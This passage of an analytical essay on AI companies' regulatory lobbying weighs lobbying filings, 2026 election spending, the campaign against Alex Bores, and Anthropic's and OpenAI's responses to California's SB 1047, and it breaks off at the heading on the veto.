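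A company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted. Yandle collected examples of regulations that cost a great deal and achieved little. US cars had to have catalytic converters, which work only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, so some drivers used leaded and ruined the converters. Their cars then polluted more than they would have with slightly modified engines and no converters. Petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have controlled emissions equally well for much less money. An AI company could fairly object in a similar way to a law that required identical tests of every model, whatever the model could do.

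A company that sincerely objects to a rule will identify the clause that doesn't work and propose another that protects people at least as well. If legislators adopt the change, the company should drop its opposition, while one trying to avoid regulation will find a new flaw. A company's response to the change is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than the quality of its original complaint, since a good lawyer can make even an insincere complaint convincing.

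Companies also object that the wrong level of government is acting, as OpenAI did when it argued that Congress and not California should regulate frontier AI. Complying with many different state laws is indeed costly. Hacker and Pierson even give a reason to think that a company seeking weak rules would sometimes prefer state regulation. Businesses can move to another state more easily than to another country, so state politicians worry more about driving investment away than national politicians do. Before the 1930s, this fear blocked many social reforms without much lobbying.

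A company that means this objection should work as hard for a federal bill as it did against the state one.

The remaining objection is that it is too early to set the rules. Yandle observed that regulations that once protected companies can leave them "hamstrung" when the technology changes. This is a serious worry in AI, where a law that identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could miss a dangerous model that needed less. A company with this worry can ask for a law that lets an agency update the details, or say what evidence would persuade it that it was time for rules. If it does neither, it gives little reason to believe that it will ever think the time is right.

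### Are these objections just excuses?

Critics often treat such objections as tools of *regulatory capture*, in which regulators consistently adopt the policies that the companies they regulate favour. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and "ethics washing", and tried to count how often they appeared in 100 news articles.

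The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They discussed every disagreement and kept only the labels they could agree on.

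The final count was 249 instances, and every article except 11 from Reuters had at least one. In 49 articles, the team also found what it considered arguments used by companies and officials to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Seven articles contained the argument that rules were unclear or inconsistent, and a few the argument that innovation should come first and regulation later.

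These numbers are hard to use as a measure of the industry's conduct. The initial disagreement shows how much judgment the labels required, and the results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues say the study doesn't measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism changed a rule. The study also covers the technology industry broadly, including disputes over privacy and copyright, and ends before most of the state and federal fights over frontier AI.

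The method doesn't test whether an objection was correct, which is the larger problem for this question. A company that complains about inconsistent rules gets the same label whether or not the rules are inconsistent. The study shows which arguments are common, and perhaps that legislators should be wary of them, but it can't distinguish a sincere company with a fair complaint from one trying to evade regulation.

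### Waiting for a better bill

Every bill has flaws, so a company can oppose any bill and still say that it supports regulation and is waiting for a better version. Critics object that nothing could refute this claim.

The critics are right about any single refusal, but a series of refusals can be stronger evidence. Suppose a sincere company would find a disqualifying flaw in half of all bills that would restrain it, and an evasive company would claim to find one in 90%. The chance of opposing five bills in a row is then about 3% for the sincere company (0.5⁵) and 59% for the evasive one (0.9⁵). Someone who first thought the company equally likely to be sincere or evasive would now put the chance that it is sincere at about 5%. But this calculation treats each bill as an independent test. If all five share a flaw, such as not binding Chinese developers, five refusals are little more evidence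 than one.

A company can keep outsiders from drawing the wrong conclusion by publishing the text of a law it would support before anyone introduces a bill. It can specify who the law would cover, what they would have to do, who could stop a model and what the penalty would be. It can also say which terms it would give up in a compromise. If legislators later propose something close to that text and the company opposes it, the company can't credibly say that it objects only to the bill's details.

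Publishing terms in advance isn't proof of sincerity either. In 1999 Philip Morris wrote down which kinds of FDA regulation it would and wouldn't accept, according to *Regulatory Strategy Project*, an article on SourceWatch, a wiki whose tobacco pages were funded by an anti-smoking foundation. The company kept to its general position for a decade and got a law it could accept. So a bill that an AI company says it would accept has to be judged like any other, above all on whether it would let anyone delay a model.

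## How to establish what a company lobbied for

A company's position on a bill is hard to establish because companies lobby through letters, phone calls, hired consultants, trade groups and campaign donations, and US law requires them to disclose only some of this activity.

### Letters and registered positions

The best evidence is a signed letter to someone who can change the bill, with proposed amendments attached. It records what the company asked for and when, and anyone can compare the amendments with the bill. Anthropic wrote such a letter about California's SB 1047 in July 2024. But companies write these letters knowing that reporters may read them. A company can praise a bill's aims while asking for its main power to be removed, so the amendments matter more than the praise. A letter also covers only one version of a bill, and the bill may be very different a month later.

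Companies also register brief positions on bills with legislatures. In California, committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists its registered supporters and opponents. Colorado requires lobbyists to report whether they are supporting, opposing or only monitoring a bill. These records show which side a company took at that stage, but not why. A company that registers as "oppose unless amended" could want to correct a definition or remove the bill's main provisions.

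### Federal lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and issues they raised, and which bodies they contacted. They don't have to report how much they spent on each bill or which side they took, so a listed topic isn't enough to identify support or opposition (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). The federal reports are also a poor guide to state lobbying in California or New York, where legislators proposed most of the relevant bills.

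Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying from July to September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the first half of the year, they spent $3.53 million and $2.22 million respectively, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million.

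Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Even totals for lobbying spending can differ between sources. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined third-quarter spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's. Another possible cause is double counting, because outside lobbying firms report fees that their clients have also reported.

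The lists of topics are slightly more informative than the totals. Anthropic listed the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls, and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI listed cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A company that wanted a pact with its rivals might well ask for antitrust protection, but sharing information is much less than agreeing to slow down, and the filing doesn't show what OpenAI asked for.

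The record spending could therefore have been for or against rules. The filings can't support what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters, which was that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic also had a pressing reason to lobby that had little to do with its general view of restraint. In June the US government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and PYMNTS lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of that summer's lobbying.

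### Testimony and trade associations

Legislators at a hearing can ask follow-up questions that a company can avoid in a letter. But many hearings are about a subject rather than a bill. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing would have restrained AI companies, but no such bill was close to passing, so he risked little by asking for one. Testimony is much better evidence when the witness says whether the company supports a particular bill as written.

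Trade associations make it harder to tell what a company lobbied for. Companies often leave unpopular opposition to a group they help fund, as the tobacco industry did over ingredient disclosure in Massachusetts. But an association with hundreds of members will take positions that some of them dislike. How much its opposition reveals about a silent member depends mostly on that member's influence within the association.

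Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large association would oppose a bill with probability 0.70 if a given member were sincere about accepting restraint, and 0.75 if the member were evading it. The likelihood ratio is 0.93, so seeing the association oppose the bill lowers a 50% probability that the member is sincere to only 48%. In a group of five companies where any member can block a position, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.5. The ratio is then 0.2, and the group's opposition lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 17%.

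When a large trade association opposes a bill, a member company that stays silent is still choosing to fund the opposition. If it disagrees, it could say so publicly in one sentence. If the bill matters to the company's stated views on safety, its silence is better evidence of its position than its membership is. A company that endorses a bill its association opposes should get credit for the endorsement, but outsiders can fairly ask whether it tried to change the association's position.

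Not every industry group lobbies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios noted at the time that the group did not plan to lobby. Membership in the group alone is therefore weak evidence of a company's position on a bill.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 midterm elections for Congress. Most of this money passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but those donors can include nonprofit advocacy groups, which generally don't have to name their own.

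The main super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, reported that its network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PAC's FEC filing showed only $50.3 million. Four people gave nearly all of that, at $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two affiliated super PACs had raised about $750,000 from other donors, so these filings don't account for roughly $74 million of the claimed total. Some of it may have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, and some may have been pledges. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had each doubled their contribution, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

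Public First is a network that supports candidates who favour stricter oversight of AI. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own. It then took back $25 million in refunds over the summer, which a spokesperson called "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

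| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | His own |
| Meta | Four super PACs | $65 million, less $25 million in refunds | The company's |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Their own |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | Their own |

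Published totals often combine money from companies with money from individuals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and "key individuals" together. That is a reasonable way to measure the industry's influence on elections, but it can't show what any one company wanted.

The money is also hard to follow once a committee has it. Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October 2026, $47 million of it to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Adding those transfers to what the other committees spent would count the same dollars twice, and a search limited to the parent committee's own campaign ads would find none. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than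 $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Does Greg Brockman speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI describes the Brockmans' donations as personal and has said it is staying out of the midterms, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted.

Brockman has made it harder to separate his political giving from OpenAI. He told WIRED that his giving was tied to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He also helps run OpenAI, and much of his wealth depends on its success. Employees had objected strongly to his donations. When he dropped plans to give Leading the Future a further $25 million, he wrote to colleagues that the super PAC "keeps reflecting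 on the company", in a message that Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes from the New York Times.

The message can support either view. Brockman was clearly thinking about OpenAI's interests when he decided how to spend his own money. But if the donations had been company policy, the staff revolt would have been about that policy, and OpenAI could have ended the revolt by changing it. It is probably fairest to count his gifts as evidence of what one powerful person at OpenAI wants. Outsiders should consider them when interpreting the company's silence or its vaguer statements, but a signed OpenAI letter on a particular bill should override them.

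The same rule applies to Anthropic. Amodei's $1 million gift, reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), is evidence about Amodei himself. The millions that Anthropic's employees gave to super PACs and candidates likewise show what those employees want, so the company can't claim credit for them.

Anthropic's $40 million is company money, so it clearly represents the company's position, but it is harder to establish what the money paid for. *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer the company had barred the use of its February donation in federal elections. Until then, many people had assumed the donation would buy campaign ads. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate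 at any level. The company may have had little choice about federal races, because it is a federal contractor and the law bars contractors from contributing to federal candidates or to political committees, as Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* explained.

The restriction matters less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. If Anthropic's half covers the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single quarter. Anthropic's donation therefore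 probably made the ads easier to fund, even though it didn't pay for them.

Anthropic cannot recover the money it donated, but it is less clear what the donations support. Anthropic said the first donation was meant to promote safeguards, American leadership in AI, and transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models. A company could want all three and still not accept a rule that delayed its own next model.

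### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for frontier developers. He ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the winner.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores through its affiliate Think Big. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million of that came from a super PAC in the Public First network, though NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* later put the network's spending at $15 million. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, an investor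 in Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%.

It is hard to say what the money achieved. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the two big AI companies.

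The choice of target is better evidence of motive than the result. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. At the time of the primary, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed, and his best-known law doesn't let anyone stop a model. Spending $8 million to defeat a candidate who wrote a transparency law looks more like an attempt to evade rules than to shape them. But Bores was also campaigning for independent safety tests and a possible "kill switch" for AI, so the donors may have been more worried about his future legislation than about the transparency law.

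The ads are nearly useless as evidence about AI policy. Ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government contracts. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that an ad from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another ad described a Texas Republican supported by Leading the Future as a "MAGA warrior".

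By the end of the midterms, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Both figures may change when the committees file their post-election reports to the FEC, due on 3 December. NDTV Profit counted wins for 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed and 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed, with two races still uncalled at the time. Leading the Future's success rate was higher partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Supporting such candidates could buy access to future legislators, but it is weak evidence that the group is seriously pushing for the federal framework it says it wants.

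Candidates do not always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the winner of Florida's governor's race, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### Reports of private lobbying

Journalists sometimes learn what a company asked for in private. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a ban on state AI laws. A quarterly filing would have shown at most that Anthropic had lobbied on the bill, not which side it took.

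Albergotti's sources were anonymous, and Anthropic declined to comment. People leak for their own reasons, and the same report described White House officials who were angry with the company. The leak made Anthropic look hostile to the administration, which was bad for its business in Washington but good for its reputation among people worried about AI. Reports like this should carry more weight if several people with different interests confirm them, or if the company later takes the same position under its own name. A rival's account should carry the least weight. Public First Action says that Leading the Future privately fights all regulation while publicly asking for a federal standard. That may be true, but Public First Action raises money by opposing Leading the Future.

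### Repairing a bill or weakening it

Private lobbying is most troubling when a company publicly supports a bill and quietly asks for changes to it. Almost every bill needs some changes, so asking for them isn't dishonest in itself. Whether a request is troubling depends on how the changes would affect the bill's power to restrain companies.

A bill might let a state's attorney general block the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A company might ask legislators to replace that phrase with a list of tests a model must pass. This would clarify the bill without weakening it if the tests are demanding and the attorney general can still block a model that fails. If the company instead asks for fines after a model has caused harm, the change would remove the power to stop a release, even if the new wording is clearer. Letting developers grade their own tests would have much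 the same effect, but less visibly. Exempting small developers would weaken the bill only if some of them can build a dangerous model.

A company can also defend a weaker bill by saying it is more likely to pass. Suppose the original bill has a 20% chance of passing and would provide 100 units of protection, while an amended version has a 50% chance and would provide 60. The amendment raises the expected protection from 20 units to 30, so someone who wanted restraint could sensibly ask for it. But the original bill's chances may be low because the company lobbied against it. If the bill would have had a 40% chance without that opposition, the company has reduced the expected protection from 40 units to 30, while appearing to rescue the bill.

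Establishing what a company lobbied for requires the dated drafts, the company's request and the final text. If a company publishes its proposed amendments when it announces its support, outsiders can compare them with the drafts and the final text. If it endorses a bill only after winning private changes, the endorsement applies to the amended version and is not evidence that the company would have accepted the original. The comparison is especially difficult in New York, because bargaining with the governor over a law's final wording often happens in private.

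## California's SB 1047 and the power to stop a release

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that could have stopped an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The frontier developers had to take positions while the outcome was still undecided, and several did so in signed letters.

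### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by *fine-tuning* (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million. Models that cost less than these dollar thresholds were exempt, however dangerous they were. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

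The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little human oversight, committed an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and publish a safety and security protocol, with sensitive parts removed. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer itself wrote the conditions for a shutdown.

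Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited releasing the model or using it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The limit on use seems to close a gap that a ban on release alone would leave, since a company could otherwise have kept a dangerous model in-house and used it to build the next one.

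The bill would have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, to have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have given legal protection to employees who told the state about dangers.

The attorney general could sue over violations. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations, so a first fine for a model at the $100 million threshold could be as high as $10 million. Fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The bill's text puts this kind of limit only on fines, though Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's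 AI safety bill* describes the final version as allowing suits only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

The developer decided whether a model's risk was unreasonable and did not need government approval in advance. The state had to persuade a judge that the developer was wrong. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

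### How good a test it was

SB 1047 does well on most of the five questions for judging a proposal. It was binding, though the injunction was a more serious threat than the fine, since $10 million is small for a company that expects billions from a model. The bill could block a release, and perhaps a training run that began without the required precautions, but it did not limit the pace of development.

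The bill also applied to most major rivals. It did not exempt companies based outside California, so OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic would all have faced the same duties. It therefore met the condition in the versions of the claim that cover leading companies or the US market, but not in the worldwide version.

SB 1047 had a good enough chance of becoming law for lobbying to matter. It received 48 votes in the Assembly, short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so the decision was effectively Governor Newsom's.

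It is harder to judge how much the bill would have burdened the companies. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said it put into law what the largest AI companies had already promised. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought its main addition to existing law was transparency. But a company loses something of value when the law binds it to a safety promise, because it can no longer drop the promise. Under SB 1047 a developer could have rewritten its protocol, but not to a standard below reasonable care.

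The state of AI in 2024 limits what anyone can infer from the companies' choices. No existing model met the bill's threshold, as Mowshowitz noted, and Anthropic thought that the models of the day were mostly incapable of causing a catastrophe. The companies were judging a rule for future models, to be enforced with tests that researchers were still inventing, and an honest company could think such a rule premature.

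Most of the statements in which AI companies say they would accept shared restraint date from 2026, after the debate over SB 1047. In 2024, Anthropic's policy still included an unconditional promise to pause. A company that opposed the bill before promising to accept shared restraint was not breaking that promise. Its position shows how it reacted when legislators offered a modest version of shared restraint, and it may have changed its mind since.

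### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) set out its position in a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. The letter was headed "Support If Amended" and made clear that Anthropic did not support the bill as written.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The bill would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, that had no experience of building such models and might have demanded the wrong precautions.

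Anthropic proposed to deter catastrophes by making companies pay for them. Each developer would decide what to put in its protocol and publish it. The state would punish companies that had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

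In mid-August the committee passed an amended bill. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly: this kind of limit applies to fines, but injunctions remain available for any violation |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
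| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly: its main tasks go to an existing agency, with a nine-member board overseeing them |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division | Yes, with full copies for the attorney general on request |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Mostly: $10 million, without the 10% rule |
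| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | Partly: no mention of deletion, but no secure storage either |
| Relax the demand for exact, reproducible test plans | Partly: developers record the tests before release instead of before training |
| Remove identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | No, though contractors get lighter duties |
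| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No: 72 hours |

Legislators also added something Anthropic hadn't asked for, which was binding state rules for the auditors.

Anthropic (2024) gave its view of the bill in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Dario Amodei. He described the new version as about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had proposed. Its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", he wrote, but "we are not certain of this". He thought that companies like his could manage the burden. He set out the pros and cons to inform the governor's decision but didn't ask him to sign. The headline of Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) is fair, though the support was heavily qualified.

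### Did Anthropic rescue the bill or weaken it?

The case for Anthropic is that it tried to fix the bill. It named the clauses it disliked and offered replacements, as a company with sincere objections would. Some of the changes were plainly improvements, such as removing the rules on uniform pricing, which had nothing to do with catastrophes. Anthropic had promised support only if it got everything it asked for, but after getting roughly half, it still told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. Wiener credited the company by name with helping to improve the bill.

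Anthropic may also have been right that the state would have enforced the wrong things. If regulators had required a poor set of tests in 2025, companies might have worked on passing them instead of finding better ones. Amodei wrote that stricter, more prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. He therefore gave a time when such rules would no longer be too early, and outsiders can check it because the period he named began in August 2026.

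Anthropic proposed removing California's power to sue a company solely because its safety plan was inadequate. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* argued that these suits were the bill's main way to prevent catastrophes, though it acknowledged that the government might also use them to impose unjustified costs. Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general could still have acted against an imminent catastrophe, but a company with a careless plan could have gone ahead as long as it published the plan and followed it. Bruna de Castro e Silva, an AI governance specialist quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*, accused companies like Anthropic of using their influence to shift the focus away from testing and oversight before release.

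Liability is also a poor deterrent for the disasters Anthropic says it fears most, because a company can't pay more than it has. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected damage is $4 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the company. A court order before release doesn't depend on how much money the company has.

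The strongest evidence for the critical view is in the August letter. Legislators had kept the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Amodei listed this among his remaining concerns and called it "a vector for overreach". So even after winning most of the argument about fines, Anthropic was still uneasy about the one provision that could have stopped a release early.

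Both readings are partly right, but they don't carry equal weight for the coordination defense. 

The power to stop a model matters more than the changes to fines and liability for judging whether a company would slow down if everyone had to. A company that sincerely wanted shared restraint would have tried to keep that power and make it more precise, for example by defining which test results justify an injunction. Anthropic tried to limit it to emergencies, which fits a company trying to shape the rules somewhat better than a sincere one. Its conduct fits poorly with a company trying to evade regulation, because such a company had no need to tell the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

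### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models. He said that the federal government has the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken that expertise. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and that the United States needed a clear federal framework to keep its advantage over China.

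Wiener replied within hours. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for national security risks. But Kwon proposed no amendments, and he didn't say the tests or the shutdown duty were unworkable. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but he doubted that it would. He added that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have no protection for their data.

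He also dismissed the threat that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to any company doing business there, wherever it was based. To avoid the bill, a company would have to give up its Californian customers.

The same fact weakens OpenAI's argument for waiting for Congress. A developer worried that rivals will race ahead should care much more about which rivals a law binds than about which government passed it. SB 1047 would have bound every major American competitor. A federal law with the same content would have bound few others, and a Chinese lab with no American business could have ignored it almost as easily as the California law. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to prefer Congress to California, though it may be a reason to oppose restraint altogether.

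The concerns about expertise and inconsistent laws are more substantial, and the bill partly addressed them. It required California's guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested AI models at the time. Its main provisions would not apply where federal law preempted them, so if Congress had later passed the national rules OpenAI wanted, those would have replaced California's.

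A company that prefers federal regulation should work as hard for a federal bill as it does against the state one. Kwon named three bills that OpenAI supported. They would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to computing for researchers, and paid for AI education. Nothing in his descriptions suggests that any of them would have let the government delay a model. Kwon's letter didn't mention the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

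Anthropic faced the same choice between state and federal regulation and came to a different conclusion. Amodei agreed that national security risks might in theory belong at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. One would expect an evading company to take OpenAI's position, but a rule-shaping company could have taken it too. A sincere company might have written the letter if it expected strong federal rules soon, but it would probably have said what those rules should be. OpenAI published its own federal proposals in 2026, but they can't show what it would have accepted in 2024.

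### Google, Meta, Musk and the employees

Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters against the bill, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. All three wrote before the August amendments, when the bill was stricter than the version Newsom received, so their letters are weaker evidence than OpenAI's.

Meta's objections were mostly about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as saying the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The complaint about liability was reasonable for a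 company that gave its models away, and the amendments addressed part of it by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. Meta has never said it would slow down if everyone had to, so it didn't break a promise by opposing the bill.

Google's opposition is consistent with what Hassabis later said at Davos, since a California law couldn't provide the worldwide agreement he wants. But it suggests that the company wouldn't accept a smaller step in the meantime.

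Trade groups still opposed the bill after it was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill and called for a national approach. That is hard to read as a complaint about details. But the chamber represents many kinds of business, so its position is weak evidence about any one AI company.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, was the most prominent industry figure to back the bill. In late August he posted that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. Because Musk controls xAI, his view is a better guide to the company's position than Brockman's donations are to OpenAI's. He was supporting a rule that could pass and would have bound his own models, which is the strongest kind of evidence. But a single post takes little effort, Musk was suing OpenAI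 at the time, and xAI was a latecomer that might have gained if the leaders had to slow down.

In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, but many of them knew how the companies tested their models, and the signers thought testing for severe harms was feasible. This makes it harder to argue that the bill's requirements were impossible to meet.

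### The veto

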